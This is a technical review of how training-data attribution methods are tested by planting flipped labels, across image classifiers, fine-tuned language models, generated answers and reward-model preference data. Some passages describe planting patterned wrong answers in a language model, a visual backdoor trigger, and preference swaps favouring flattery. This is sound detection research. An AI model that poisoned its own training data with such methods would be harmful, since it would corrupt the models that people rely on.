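Mai and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUC-ROCs for ranking the wrong labels first. The transferred score needs features from a separate network, which was either one trained on the images' true labels or CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Data-OOB, a different valuation method, scores an example by the probability that models trained without it assign to its label.

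| Error rate | Transferred score, true-label features | Transferred score, CLIP features | Data-OOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, synthetic | 0.995 | 0.773 | 0.000 |
| 15%, synthetic | 0.906 | 0.610 | 0.001 |
| 5%, synthetic | 0.041 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 3.98%, human | 0.072 | 0.758 | 0.965 |

Data-OOB reverses in the opposite direction because it learns from the complementary labels as if they were ordinary ones. At a 5% error rate, its models learn that trucks rarely carry the "truck" label, so one that does looks suspicious. At 15%, "truck" is the most common label on trucks, so the errors look like the most trustworthy examples.

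The problem went unnoticed in synthetic tests because they often used error rates above $1/M$. With ten classes and a 25% error rate, the transferred score seems to work almost perfectly. People make far fewer mistakes than that with complementary labels. In the four human-labelled datasets that Mai and colleagues used, which have 10 or 20 classes, error rates ranged from 2.3% to 4.8%, always below $1/M$.

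The proof and the synthetic results are convincing, but the reversal on human labels depends on the features. With CLIP features, the transferred score had an AUC-ROC of 0.758 on the human errors. People don't choose complementary labels uniformly, so the formula only roughly applies to their labels.

For ordinary labels flipped uniformly among $M$ classes, the corresponding crossover is at a noise rate of $1 - 1/M$, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. The overall noise rate in standard flipped-label tests is well below this, but the rate within a subgroup can exceed it, as it does in the two-class group of ten examples when more than five labels are flipped.

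### Synthetic flips compared with human errors

People tend to confuse things that look alike. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced the human-labeled datasets CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, found that human errors depend on the image's features. In text classification, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that losses on human errors overlapped considerably with losses on clean examples, while losses on uniform and class-based flips were distinctly higher.

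Human labeling errors also seem to affect the model less than random flips do. *Laplace Sample Information* (Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measures an example's unique information by how much the distribution of a model's parameters changes after retraining without it. On CIFAR-10N, human errors carried less unique information than random flips, though more than correct labels. Even an accurate attribution method therefore has a weaker signal for detecting human errors.

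In 2023, Srikanth and colleagues tested TracIn self-influence on both kinds of error. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on each set of labels and computed TracIn from the last layer at five checkpoints. TracIn only ranks examples, so they used confident learning to decide how many to flag. Because F1 depends on the error rate, the table also shows the F1 from flagging every example.

| Dataset | Errors | F1 of TracIn | F1 from flagging everything |
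|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60%, uniform | 0.970 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30%, one wrong class per true class | 0.958 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10%, highest-scoring wrong class | 0.906 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17%, human | 0.914 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60%, uniform | 0.908 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30%, one wrong class per true class | 0.715 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10%, highest-scoring wrong class | 0.618 | 0.18 |
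| CIFAR-100 | 40%, human | 0.774 | 0.57 |

TracIn did worse on human errors than on uniform flips, by 0.056 on CIFAR-10 and 0.134 on CIFAR-100. The different error rates account for some of that gap, but we can't tell how much from the table.

The newer benchmark by Pickler and colleagues includes no attribution scores, but it allows a closer comparison of human errors with uniform flips. On CIFAR-10, the margin of average probabilities missed 12.6% of human errors at a 40% noise rate, compared with 7.2% of uniform flips at a 20% rate and 5.7% at a 50% rate. The final training loss missed 15.8% of the same human errors and 8.5% of uniform flips at the 50% rate. Both detectors missed human errors about twice as often as uniform flips. The difference in noise rates can't explain this, because the human error rate lies between the two synthetic rates.

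An experimenter can also match the noise rates directly. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) took the images whose human and original labels differed, and replaced the original label with the human one in a random sample just large enough to reach the intended noise rate. This only works up to the human noise rate, which is 17% or 40% for the label sets it used.

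### Checks to add to the test

**AUC-ROC by class and subgroup.** Classes can be defined by the original label or by the label used in training, and the choice matters when flips go in one direction, such as from 9 to 4. Among images originally labelled 9, the AUC-ROC compares flipped 9s with clean 9s, so only the label differs and not the kind of image. Among images now labelled 4, it compares flipped 9s with real 4s, which is the comparison a person checking that class would face. Subgroups can come from known attributes, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, or from clustering the images by features from a network trained without the corrupted labels. Results for small subgroups are imprecise. With 20 flipped and 180 clean examples, an AUC-ROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06.

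Besides uniform and class-dependent flips, the test should include at least one rule that makes errors depend on the input. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) proposes cluster-based noise, which imitates how human errors depend on an image's features. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) instead uses the mistakes of a reference network. A label changes from class $a$ to class $b$ with a probability proportional to $e^{T_{ab}}$, where $T$ is the network's table of confusions between classes. The scale of $T$ makes a big difference. If $T$ contains proportions, a confusion rate of 10% makes a flip only 1.1 times as likely as a rate of zero, so the rule is nearly uniform. If it contains raw counts, almost all the flips from a class can go to a single other class. Making the probabilities directly proportional to the confusion rates avoids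 both problems.

Another useful test is to flip the labels of 20%, 50% and then 80% of one recognisable subgroup while keeping the total number of flips fixed. Accurate leave-one-out scores should rank the flipped examples first within the subgroup at 20% and last at 80%. If a method still ranks them first at 80%, it is detecting wrong labels in some other way, perhaps using trusted examples, rather than measuring leave-one-out effects.

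A reviewer should sort the 100 or so highest-scoring unflipped examples into those with labels that were already wrong, ambiguous cases, and rare or unusual examples with correct labels. Mixing in random unflipped examples, without telling the reviewer which are which, shows whether the high-scoring ones are more unusual. If many labels were already wrong, the measured AUC-ROC may understate how well the method finds errors. If most of the high-scoring examples are unusual but correctly labeled, the experimenter can remove a few and retrain with several seeds. A sharp rise in the loss on the removed examples would mean that their high scores were correct.

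## Running the test on language models

The test applies most directly to language models that classify sentences, because each sentence has a single label to flip. For example, the experimenter relabels a positive film review "negative" and fine-tunes a pretrained model on the corrupted data. Most studies take their sentences from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

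Fine-tuning often trains only a small number of added parameters, and attribution methods then use only the gradients for those. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. With a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix and a LoRA rank of 4, the thin matrices have 8,192 entries in total, compared with about a million in the full matrix.

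Most of these studies use clean-set influence on the validation loss instead of self-influence. With two classes, it is easy to see why flipped sentences should stand out. Let $a$ be the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", $p$ the probability of "positive", and $y$ the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative). The gradient of the loss is

$$(p - y)\,\nabla_\theta a.$$

If the model gives a positive review a probability of 0.9, flipping its label changes $p - y$ from −0.1 to 0.9. The whole gradient reverses direction and becomes nine times as long, so training on the review now worsens predictions on similar validation sentences instead of improving them.

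### DataInf and the exact calculation

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues tested DataInf, their approximation of the influence function, using a design that many later studies follow. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, on four two-class GLUE tasks with 20% of the training labels flipped at random. In the main experiment, they used LoRA matrices of rank 4 and averaged the AUC-ROC over 20 runs.

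With so few trained parameters, they could also compute the influence function with an exact matrix inverse, a method they call Exact. Only the inversion is exact. The method still builds its matrix from gradients instead of second derivatives, treats each layer separately and adds damping, so its scores can differ from the effects of retraining.

DataInf avoids the large inversion by swapping two operations. If $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$ and $\lambda$ is the damping, it replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

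$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i \rVert^2}\Big).$$

The expression on the right needs only products of gradients, but the swap can cause a large error. For example, with one parameter, a damping of 0.1, and two examples whose squared gradients are 0.01 and 1, the correct inverse is 1.65 and the average of inverses is 5.0. This error leaves the ranking unchanged because it multiplies every score by the same factor, but with many parameters the error can change the ranking because it affects some directions more than others. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend DataInf for LoRA.

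DataInf had a clearly higher AUC-ROC than LiSSA and the plain gradient product on all four tasks. It roughly matched Exact and sometimes beat it. On the question-pair task, scoring 4,500 training examples took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and 11,279 seconds (over three hours) with Exact.

Kwon and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why DataInf sometimes beat Exact. First, Exact was not designed to detect wrong labels, and a correctly labelled but ambiguous sentence can have a large influence. Second, the damping may have made Exact worse, a possibility they left for later work.

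Both methods used the same damping, but it affects them very differently. The study set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry, so in a block of 4,096 parameters, the squared length of a typical gradient is about 41,000 times $\lambda$. If all the gradients have equal length and 1% of their total squared length lies in one direction, Exact reduces the weight of that direction to 1/411 of the weight of a direction that no gradient uses, while DataInf reduces it only to 99%. Exact therefore gives rare directions much more relative weight than DataInf does. That can help to find a memorised flip, but it also raises the scores of unusual clean sentences, which fits both explanations.

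DataInf's scores correlated only moderately with those of Exact. On the paraphrase task with rank-1 LoRA, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the gradient product and 0.45 for LiSSA. A method can therefore find flips as well as the exact calculation does while giving quite different scores, so the test is a limited measure of how accurate the scores are.

### More accurate inverses and smaller gradients

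Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, tried to improve detection by inverting the matrix more accurately. They used Schulz's method, which starts from a guess $X_0$ for the inverse of a matrix $A$ and repeats

$$X_{t+1} = X_t\,(2I - A X_t).$$

For the number 0.5 and a starting guess of 1, the first three steps give 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, close to the true inverse of 2. The method needs only multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. In tests on random matrices, it reached a low error at every size, while the errors of LiSSA and DataInf often grew large.

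Zhou and colleagues also made the matrix smaller by assuming that the columns of each LoRA gradient are independent and average to zero. At rank 16, this cuts the memory for the matrix to 1/256. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, object that the assumption often fails in practice, but HyperINF's detection was at least as good with the small matrix as with the full one.

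The flipped-label test used RoBERTa-large on six GLUE tasks, with 20% of the labels flipped, and was run with three seeds. The table shows the average share of flipped labels found.

| Method | In the first 20% inspected | In the first 40% inspected |
|---|---|---|
| HyperINF | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| DataInf | 51.7% | 61.1% |
| TracIn | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| LiSSA | 36.4% | 46.0% |
| Random order | 20% | 40% |

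HyperINF's lead over DataInf grows from 6 points to 11 between the two columns. The first fifth of DataInf's ranking left out 48.3% of the flips. If those were spread evenly over the other four fifths, the second fifth would contain 12.1% of all flips, but it held only 9.4%, so flips must be more common further down the list, where the score marks sentences as helpful. TracIn and LiSSA show the same pattern, while HyperINF's second fifth contained more flips than an even spread would give.

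HyperINF did better than DataInf on five of the six tasks. The exception was SST2, which involves classifying the sentiment of film reviews. There, DataInf found 75.0% of the flipped labels in the first fifth of the ranking and HyperINF found 69.0%, though DataInf's results varied more between seeds.

Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri instead discarded most of the gradient. Their method, which they call dropout, keeps the same random selection of entries for every example and computes the influence function from those alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with 20% of the labels flipped and reduced the gradients to 16 entries. The table gives the average AUC-ROC over five runs with rank-2 LoRA. MRPC is the paraphrase task, QNLI involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP is the question-pair task.

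| Method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, full gradients | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
| Influence function, dropout | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| DataInf | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.934 |
| Gradient product | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.814 |
| LiSSA | 0.665 | 0.498 | 0.578 | 0.509 |

Dropout barely reduced detection performance on three tasks and improved it by 0.13 on SST2. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri suggest that full gradients contain redundant information that harms detection. The two-class gradient formula gives a simpler reason why so few entries can be enough. Every entry contains the factor $p - y$, so flipping a label reverses the sign of every entry, and even a small sample shows the reversal.

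With rank-8 LoRA on QNLI, the inverse-Hessian calculation took an average of 4.83 seconds for the compression methods and 13.38 seconds for DataInf. Small differences in AUC-ROC mean little here because the scores varied widely between runs. On SST2 at rank 8, dropout averaged 0.838 and DataInf 0.821, but both had standard deviations of about 0.19 across the five runs, so a single run could have given a very different score.

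The DataInf, HyperINF and dropout experiments don't include a ranking by training loss, so they don't show whether any of these methods beats it.

### Which layers to use

Large models have too many parameters for most attribution methods, so experimenters often compute scores from only some of the layers. A 2022 study recommended using the word embeddings, the model's first layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. It argued that the gradients of different training examples tend to cancel in other layers, making scores from those layers less informative.

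Vitel and Chhabra tested this advice in 2025 on RoBERTa-large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They added label noise to eight GLUE datasets and divided each model into the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head. They judged each group of layers by test accuracy after filtering out the most harmful 30% of examples, with ten seeds per configuration. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after filtering.

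The best layers varied by model. On Mistral 7B, the first half of the attention layers did best, and the best groups of layers beat the worst by 10% to 15%. Early and middle layers also did best on Qwen, but on RoBERTa the last six attention layers did best when scored with DataInf. The classification head usually did worst, which matters when comparing these results with image studies, because many of those use only the last layer.

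But the head did poorly partly because its scores were averaged. When the scores were combined by voting instead, TracIn on Mistral's head ranked first, so the head's gradients must have contained useful information that averaging hid.

On Llama, no group of layers beat removing examples at random when scores were averaged, even though the filtering removed many wrong labels. DataInf on the second group of attention layers came closest, with a win rate of 0.64, the same as random removal. (The win rate is the share of paired comparisons with other configurations in which a method gave higher accuracy.)

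Retraining after every filtering step takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra propose predicting the benefit of filtering from two detection statistics. The first is the noise detection rate, the share of all wrong labels that are among the removed examples. The second is the area under the detection curve, which ranks methods exactly as AUC-ROC does when the noise rate is fixed. Both statistics usually had a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with accuracy after filtering when scores were averaged, and often 0.8 to 0.9 with voting.

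Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 are not reliable enough for every configuration. The statistics can help choose between two attribution methods, but the Llama result shows that they can't establish that filtering by either one is better than removing examples at random.

### Free-text answers

When a model generates text, its training examples have no single label to flip, so the experimenter has to corrupt part of the text instead. The choice of target quantity then determines which corruptions the attribution scores can find.

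*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* tested this with ScienceQA, whose multiple-choice questions come with written explanations. It fine-tuned the open language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples using rank-16 LoRA. In 500 of them, the explanation was intact but the final answer was wrong. In one, the explanation says a car key is about 2 inches long, but the answer given is "2 feet". In another 500, the answer was right but the explanation came from a different question. The remaining 4,000 were clean.

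The study scored the training examples by their influence on 500 clean validation questions, using four target quantities:

- response loss, averaged over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the explanation and answer
- explanation loss, averaged over the explanation alone
- answer logit, the logit of the correct answer letter
- answer margin, the hard margin for that letter

For each type of corruption, all other examples counted as clean, so chance AUPRC was 0.10. For corrupted answers, the answer logit and answer margin gave AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94 across four attribution methods, while explanation loss gave only 0.11 to 0.13. Explanation loss did better for corrupted explanations, where GradSim had an AUPRC of 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

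Response loss includes the answer but was still better at detecting corrupted explanations than corrupted answers, because it is averaged over all the tokens in the response. In a 40-token response, a wrong answer letter might raise the loss on that token from 0.1 to 4, which raises the average by only about 0.1. A mismatched explanation can change the loss on most of the tokens.

Dilution affects the influence score twice. If the training response has $T$ tokens and the validation response has $T'$, the product of their gradients is

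$$\frac{1}{T\,T'} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T'} g_s \cdot g'_t,$$

where $g_s$ and $g'_t$ are the gradients of the losses on single tokens. With 40 tokens in each, the sum has 1,600 terms, and only one of them compares the two answer letters. If the target quantity is the answer logit, the sum has 40 terms, one of which compares the answers. An experimenter who corrupts short answers inside long responses should therefore use a target quantity for the answer alone.

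The same reversal appeared on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, the best AUPRC was 0.971 for corrupted answers and 0.731 for corrupted explanations.

A simpler score did even better on Qwen's corrupted answers. It multiplies the similarity of two examples' internal features by their error signals, which measure how the loss or target quantity changes with the model's output. Similarity alone had an AUPRC of 0.100, no better than chance, but the combined score reached 0.984. The combined score fell to 0.320 with features from the last layer and stayed above 0.97 with features from the middle layers, which agrees with the advice to look beyond the last layer.

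The study also planted errors that follow a pattern. In 500 of 5,000 training examples, it paired a certain phrase in a certain context with a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted answer on 80.9% of new questions with the same combination. TracIn found the planted errors with an AUPRC of 0.872 when the target was the logit of the planted answer on questions that contained the pattern, even though removing any one error should have little effect because the others reinforce the same pattern.

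Removing TracIn's top 500 examples and retraining cut the rate of planted answers to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after removing all the planted examples. When the questions lacked the phrase or the target was the correct answer, no combination of attribution method and target quantity scored above 0.309. To find errors with a pattern, the experimenter needs target examples that show the resulting behaviour, and so must already know about it.

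### Swapped preferences

Experimenters can also flip the labels in preference data. Each example contains a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$, and later use the scores to train a chatbot. To flip an example, experimenters swap the preferred ("chosen") and rejected responses.

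The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded preference:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

For TracIn at one checkpoint, self-influence is therefore proportional to

$$(1-p)^2\, \lVert \nabla_\theta r_{\text{chosen}} - \nabla_\theta r_{\text{rejected}} \rVert^2.$$

A swap replaces $p$ with $1 - p$ and leaves the second factor unchanged. If the model assigned the original preference a high probability ($p$ = 0.95), the swap multiplies self-influence by 361. If the two responses were about equally good ($p$ = 0.6), the swap multiplies self-influence by only 2.25. Swaps are hard to find when the responses are about equally good, and preference data contains many such pairs.

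Swaps can also be hard to notice in the reward model's behaviour. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped up to 50% of the preferences in a public Anthropic dataset. The average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses halved only when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, DeBERTa, and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Some of this robustness is expected. If people agree on a type of pair 90% of the time, a perfectly fitted model has a reward gap of 2.2, and randomly swapping 19% of the labels halves it.

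In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on label swaps that follow a pattern. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model with LoRA on 15,000 pairs from the same Anthropic data. In one experiment, they swapped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, imitating people who mistake length for quality. In another, they swapped 4.17% to favour responses that flatter the user or agree too readily. They scored the pairs with a compressed version of DataInf, which shrank each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

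Each validation set was matched to one bias. The length set had 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short, and the flattery set had 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective. Influence scores had an AUC-ROC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Baselines that used the reward model's confidence in the recorded preference, or distance from the validation pairs, reached about 0.6. Confidence in the recorded preference gives the same ranking as the training loss, so influence clearly beat the loss here.

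The result for length is less impressive than it looks, because none of the baselines measured length. In every swapped pair, the chosen response is the longer one. If this is also true of half the unswapped pairs, with similar differences in length, then ranking pairs by how much longer the chosen response is would give an AUC-ROC of about 0.75 without a model. Experiments that plant a known bias should include a baseline that measures it directly. The flattery result is harder to explain this way, since no simple count identifies flattery.

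As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but using pairs from a different preference dataset lowered the AUC-ROC sharply, to 0.620.

Min and colleagues then applied the length detector to the original, unswapped data. People checked the 100 pairs ranked most harmful and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correctly labelled and 15 ties. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 mislabelled. Automatically reversing all 100 flagged preferences would have introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

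## What a good result shows about an attribution method

Researchers use a high AUC-ROC on flipped labels as evidence that a method's scores find wrong labels, and also as evidence that they predict how removing training data would change the model. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri treat a high AUC-ROC as a sign that a method is good at identifying mislabelled data, while Kwon and colleagues use it to measure the quality of the influence values. The test directly supports the claim about wrong labels, at least for errors like the ones planted. The claim about removal needs other evidence, because a method can pass the test without predicting anything about removal.

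### A method that passes without attributing anything

A set of $n$ training examples has $n^2$ attribution scores, one for every ordered pair. Self-influence uses only the $n$ scores where the training example and the target are the same. With 5,000 examples, that is 5,000 scores out of 25 million, or 0.02%. It also doesn't use scores on new targets, such as the message that the spam filter wrongly discarded.

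It is therefore easy to construct a useless method that passes:

$$S(z_i, z_j) = \begin{cases} L(z_i, \hat\theta) & \text{if } i = j, \\ \text{a random number} & \text{if } i \neq j. \end{cases}$$

Suppose an attribution method uses each example's training loss as its self-influence and assigns random scores to its influence on other examples. The method finds flipped labels exactly as well as the loss does, which is often very well. But someone who uses it to find out why a spam filter discarded a message gets a random list of training emails.

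Real methods compute the whole table with one formula, but the diagonal can still hide serious faults. At a single checkpoint, TracIn's score is proportional to

$$g_i \cdot g_j = \lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_j \rVert \cos\phi_{ij},$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the angle between the two gradients. On the diagonal the angle is zero, so the test checks only the lengths. If a software bug replaced every gradient with a random vector of the same length, the AUC-ROC would stay exactly the same, while the scores between different examples would turn into noise.

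Gradient cosine has the opposite problem, because its AUC-ROC on self-influence is always 0.5, even when its other scores are informative. Neither passing nor failing the test is therefore enough to determine whether a method can do attribution.

Clean-set influence uses scores between different examples, but it adds them up before ranking. Suppose a method gives training example $z_i$ the score $-L(z_i, \hat\theta)/m$ on each of the $m$ trusted examples. These scores sum to the negative of that example's training loss, so the method again matches the loss baseline. It also returns the same list of training emails for every query message.

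### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score checks whether attribution scores predict the outputs of retrained models. Deng and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw random subsets $A_1, \dots, A_B$ of the training set, all of the same size. They use 50 subsets, each with half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output $f_b(z')$ on the target $z'$.
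3. Predict that output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between the predicted and the actual outputs.

In symbols, with $\rho$ for the Spearman correlation,

$$\text{LDS}(z') = \rho\Big( \big\{f_b(z')\big\}_{b=1}^{B},\; \Big\{\sum_{z_i \in A_b} S(z_i, z')\Big\}_{b=1}^{B} \Big).$$

The experimenter then averages this over many targets. If the output is a loss, helpful examples need negative scores here, because they lower it.

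Suppose the target is the discarded message and the output is its logit for "not spam". The scores in the four subsets add up to 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and the four retrained filters give logits of 3.1, 3.4, 2.2 and 1.9. The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two subsets, so their correlation is 0.8. The method with random scores off the diagonal would have an average correlation of about zero.

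The linear datamodeling score also fails to detect some errors. Doubling every attribution score doesn't change it, and neither does adding a constant to each one, since all the subsets have the same size. The prediction also assumes that effects add up. If the training set contains two copies of an email, the leave-one-out effect of each copy is close to zero, but about a quarter of random halves contain neither copy. A method that reported every leave-one-out effect perfectly would wrongly predict no change for those subsets. The score therefore measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing large random groups, which can differ from how well it predicts the effect of removing one example.

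### Three measures on the same methods

The *dattri* benchmark by Deng and colleagues compares methods on the linear datamodeling score, AUC-ROC for detecting flipped labels, and the correlation between their scores and true leave-one-out effects. To measure the leave-one-out effects, they trained 5,000 models per architecture, each without one of 5,000 MNIST images.

For logistic regression, the measures largely agreed, except on gradient cosine, which necessarily fails the flipped-label test. Every method beat chance at predicting retrained models, influence functions were among the best, and some methods had an AUC-ROC close to 1.

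The measures gave different results for neural networks. On a three-layer network trained on MNIST, with about 110,000 parameters, no method predicted the leave-one-out effects well, but most were better than chance at finding flipped labels. The table simplifies Deng and colleagues' summary, which covers several networks and datasets.

| Method, on neural networks | Leave-one-out correlation | Linear datamodeling score | AUC-ROC for flips |
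|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about chance | well above chance | well above chance |
| TracIn | about chance | above chance | above chance |
| Influence function, LiSSA | about chance | above chance | above chance |
| Influence function, Arnoldi | about chance | about chance | above chance |
| Representer points | about chance | about chance | above chance |
| Gradient cosine | about chance | above chance | about chance |

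Like the constructed method, representer points and the Arnoldi version of the influence function, which uses a compressed Hessian, found flips but did not predict the outputs of retrained networks. Gradient cosine predicted those outputs but did not find flips. The leave-one-out column provides little evidence about any of the methods, because randomness in training can easily hide the effect of one image among 5,000.

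On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, only TRAK found flipped labels better than chance. Deng and colleagues report each method's best result over a range of settings, which inflates the AUC-ROCs, but TRAK had only two settings and most influence functions had six, so tuning does not explain its lead. Ensembling might explain it, because TRAK averaged over up to 50 networks, and the benchmark trained its networks for ensembles on random halves of the data. If the flipped-label experiment used such networks too, about half of them never saw a given flip and so could not have memorised it.

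### Would the true effects pass?

If the flipped-label test measured accuracy, the true effects of the training examples should get a nearly perfect result. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, came close to checking this. They consider someone who has only the finished model and can't rerun its training. The measurable quantity is then how sensitive the model is to each example when training continues:

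$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[ L(z', \theta_{\text{more}, -i}) - L(z', \theta_{\text{more}}) \big].$$

Here $\theta_{\text{more}}$ is the parameter vector after further training on all the data, and $\theta_{\text{more}, -i}$ is the parameter vector after further training without $z_i$. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the effect of training for longer. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over random orders of the data.

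In one experiment, researchers flipped 20% of the labels in a small group of training examples, measured each example's effect with one more epoch of training, and computed how well these effects separated flipped examples from clean ones. They averaged the results over 40 trials.

| Dataset | Examples measured | AUC-ROC of the measured effects | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit records) | 100 | 0.758 | 0.008 |
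| Folktables (predicting income from census data) | 100 | 0.627 | 0.012 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 50 | 0.995 | 0.003 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that further training aligns with detecting mislabelled data. That is true of the film reviews, but the other two results give reason for caution about the test. On the census data, a method that reproduced the measured effects perfectly would have an AUC-ROC of only 0.627. Another method with an AUC-ROC of 0.75 would be better at finding flipped labels, but it could not match the measured effects perfectly.

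The values are probably low partly because income and credit outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose the best guess from the features is correct 80% of the time. That guess then disagrees with 20% of clean labels and 80% of flipped ones. If a score shows only whether the label and the guess disagree, a flipped example scores higher than a clean one in 64% of pairs and ties in another 32%, which gives an AUC-ROC of 0.80. Graded scores can do somewhat better, but many clean examples will still look like errors. Noise in the measured effects may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

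These effects describe how the finished model responds to more training, which may differ from the effects of retraining from scratch. On two small regression datasets, Wei and colleagues found that gradient-based scores had almost no correlation with leave-one-out retraining, although several of them matched further training well at first. The figures of 0.758 and 0.627 show that an experimenter can't assume the ceiling is 1, but the ceiling may be different for other kinds of true effect.

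### When a worse approximation finds more flips

DataInf sometimes found more flipped labels than the exact influence calculation it approximates, although its scores correlated only moderately with the exact ones. Kwon and colleagues found that this correlation generally fell as the LoRA rank rose. A less accurate calculation can therefore get a higher AUC-ROC, so an improvement in AUC-ROC after a change to the inverse-Hessian calculation is not evidence that the new calculation is more accurate. Comparing the scores directly with the exact ones, on a model small enough to allow it, tests accuracy.

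The detection result doesn't show why DataInf works, either. Wei and colleagues compared it with the plain gradient product and found that the two sets of scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95. They rewrote DataInf's formula as a gradient product for each layer, divided by that layer's damping, minus a correction that seemed to be small. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, the damping was proportional to the average squared gradient in the layer, so dividing by it gives layers with small gradients more weight. DataInf's clear lead over the gradient product may come mainly from this reweighting. Running the gradient product with the same layer weights would show whether it does, and would take little extra computation.

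### The case for known corruptions

The strongest argument for tests with planted errors is that the alternative, comparing scores with leave-one-out effects, is often worse. A method can't be expected to match effects that change between training runs. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard found that leave-one-out effects barely agree between runs, and they argue that these effects are not a gold standard for neural networks. Averaging the effects over several models helps only sometimes. The correlation between the average over 20 models and the average over 20 others was 0.595 on MNIST but 0.007 on CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters.

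They propose planting examples whose influence is beyond doubt. They added a small visual trigger to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the network learned to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. They then computed scores between the training images and new images with the trigger. A sound method should rate the planted images as more influential than the clean ones. After averaging over 20 models, every method did so on MNIST, but on CoMNIST only the two versions of TracIn and gradient cosine did.

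This is good evidence for testing with known corruptions, but weaker evidence for the usual flipped-label test. The trigger test uses scores between different examples, and gradient cosine passes it. The planted images also have a known joint effect, because nothing else in the training data links the trigger with the digit 1. Random flips have no common effect of this kind. However, removing one of the 100 planted images changes little, so the trigger test favours methods that give credit to every contributing example over methods that estimate leave-one-out effects.

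*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* offers another defence. It argues that influence functions in neural networks give accurate answers to a different question from the one leave-one-out retraining answers. The study calls the quantity they approximate the proximal Bregman response. To compute it for example $z_i$, the experimenter starts from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ and minimises

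$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training set, as if the model's own predicted probabilities were the labels. The second removes the example's contribution to the loss, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. The result shows how the trained model would adjust to the example's removal while changing as little else as possible.

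For a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST, the influence function's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.35 with those of continued training from the final parameters, and over 0.9 with the proximal Bregman response. These figures come from removing only 20 training images, so the 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.23 and doesn't rule out a modest relationship. The gap between 0.01 and 0.9 is far too large to be chance.

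In the study's MNIST test, self-influence scores computed from the proximal Bregman response placed over 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, and influence functions also helped find them. Scores can therefore be useful for cleaning a dataset even when they are far from the results of leave-one-out retraining. But the result also confirms that a method can find flipped labels without being able to predict retraining. The study calls the recovery of corrupted examples an indirect signal that makes it difficult to improve influence estimates, and recommends comparing the estimates with the proximal Bregman response instead.

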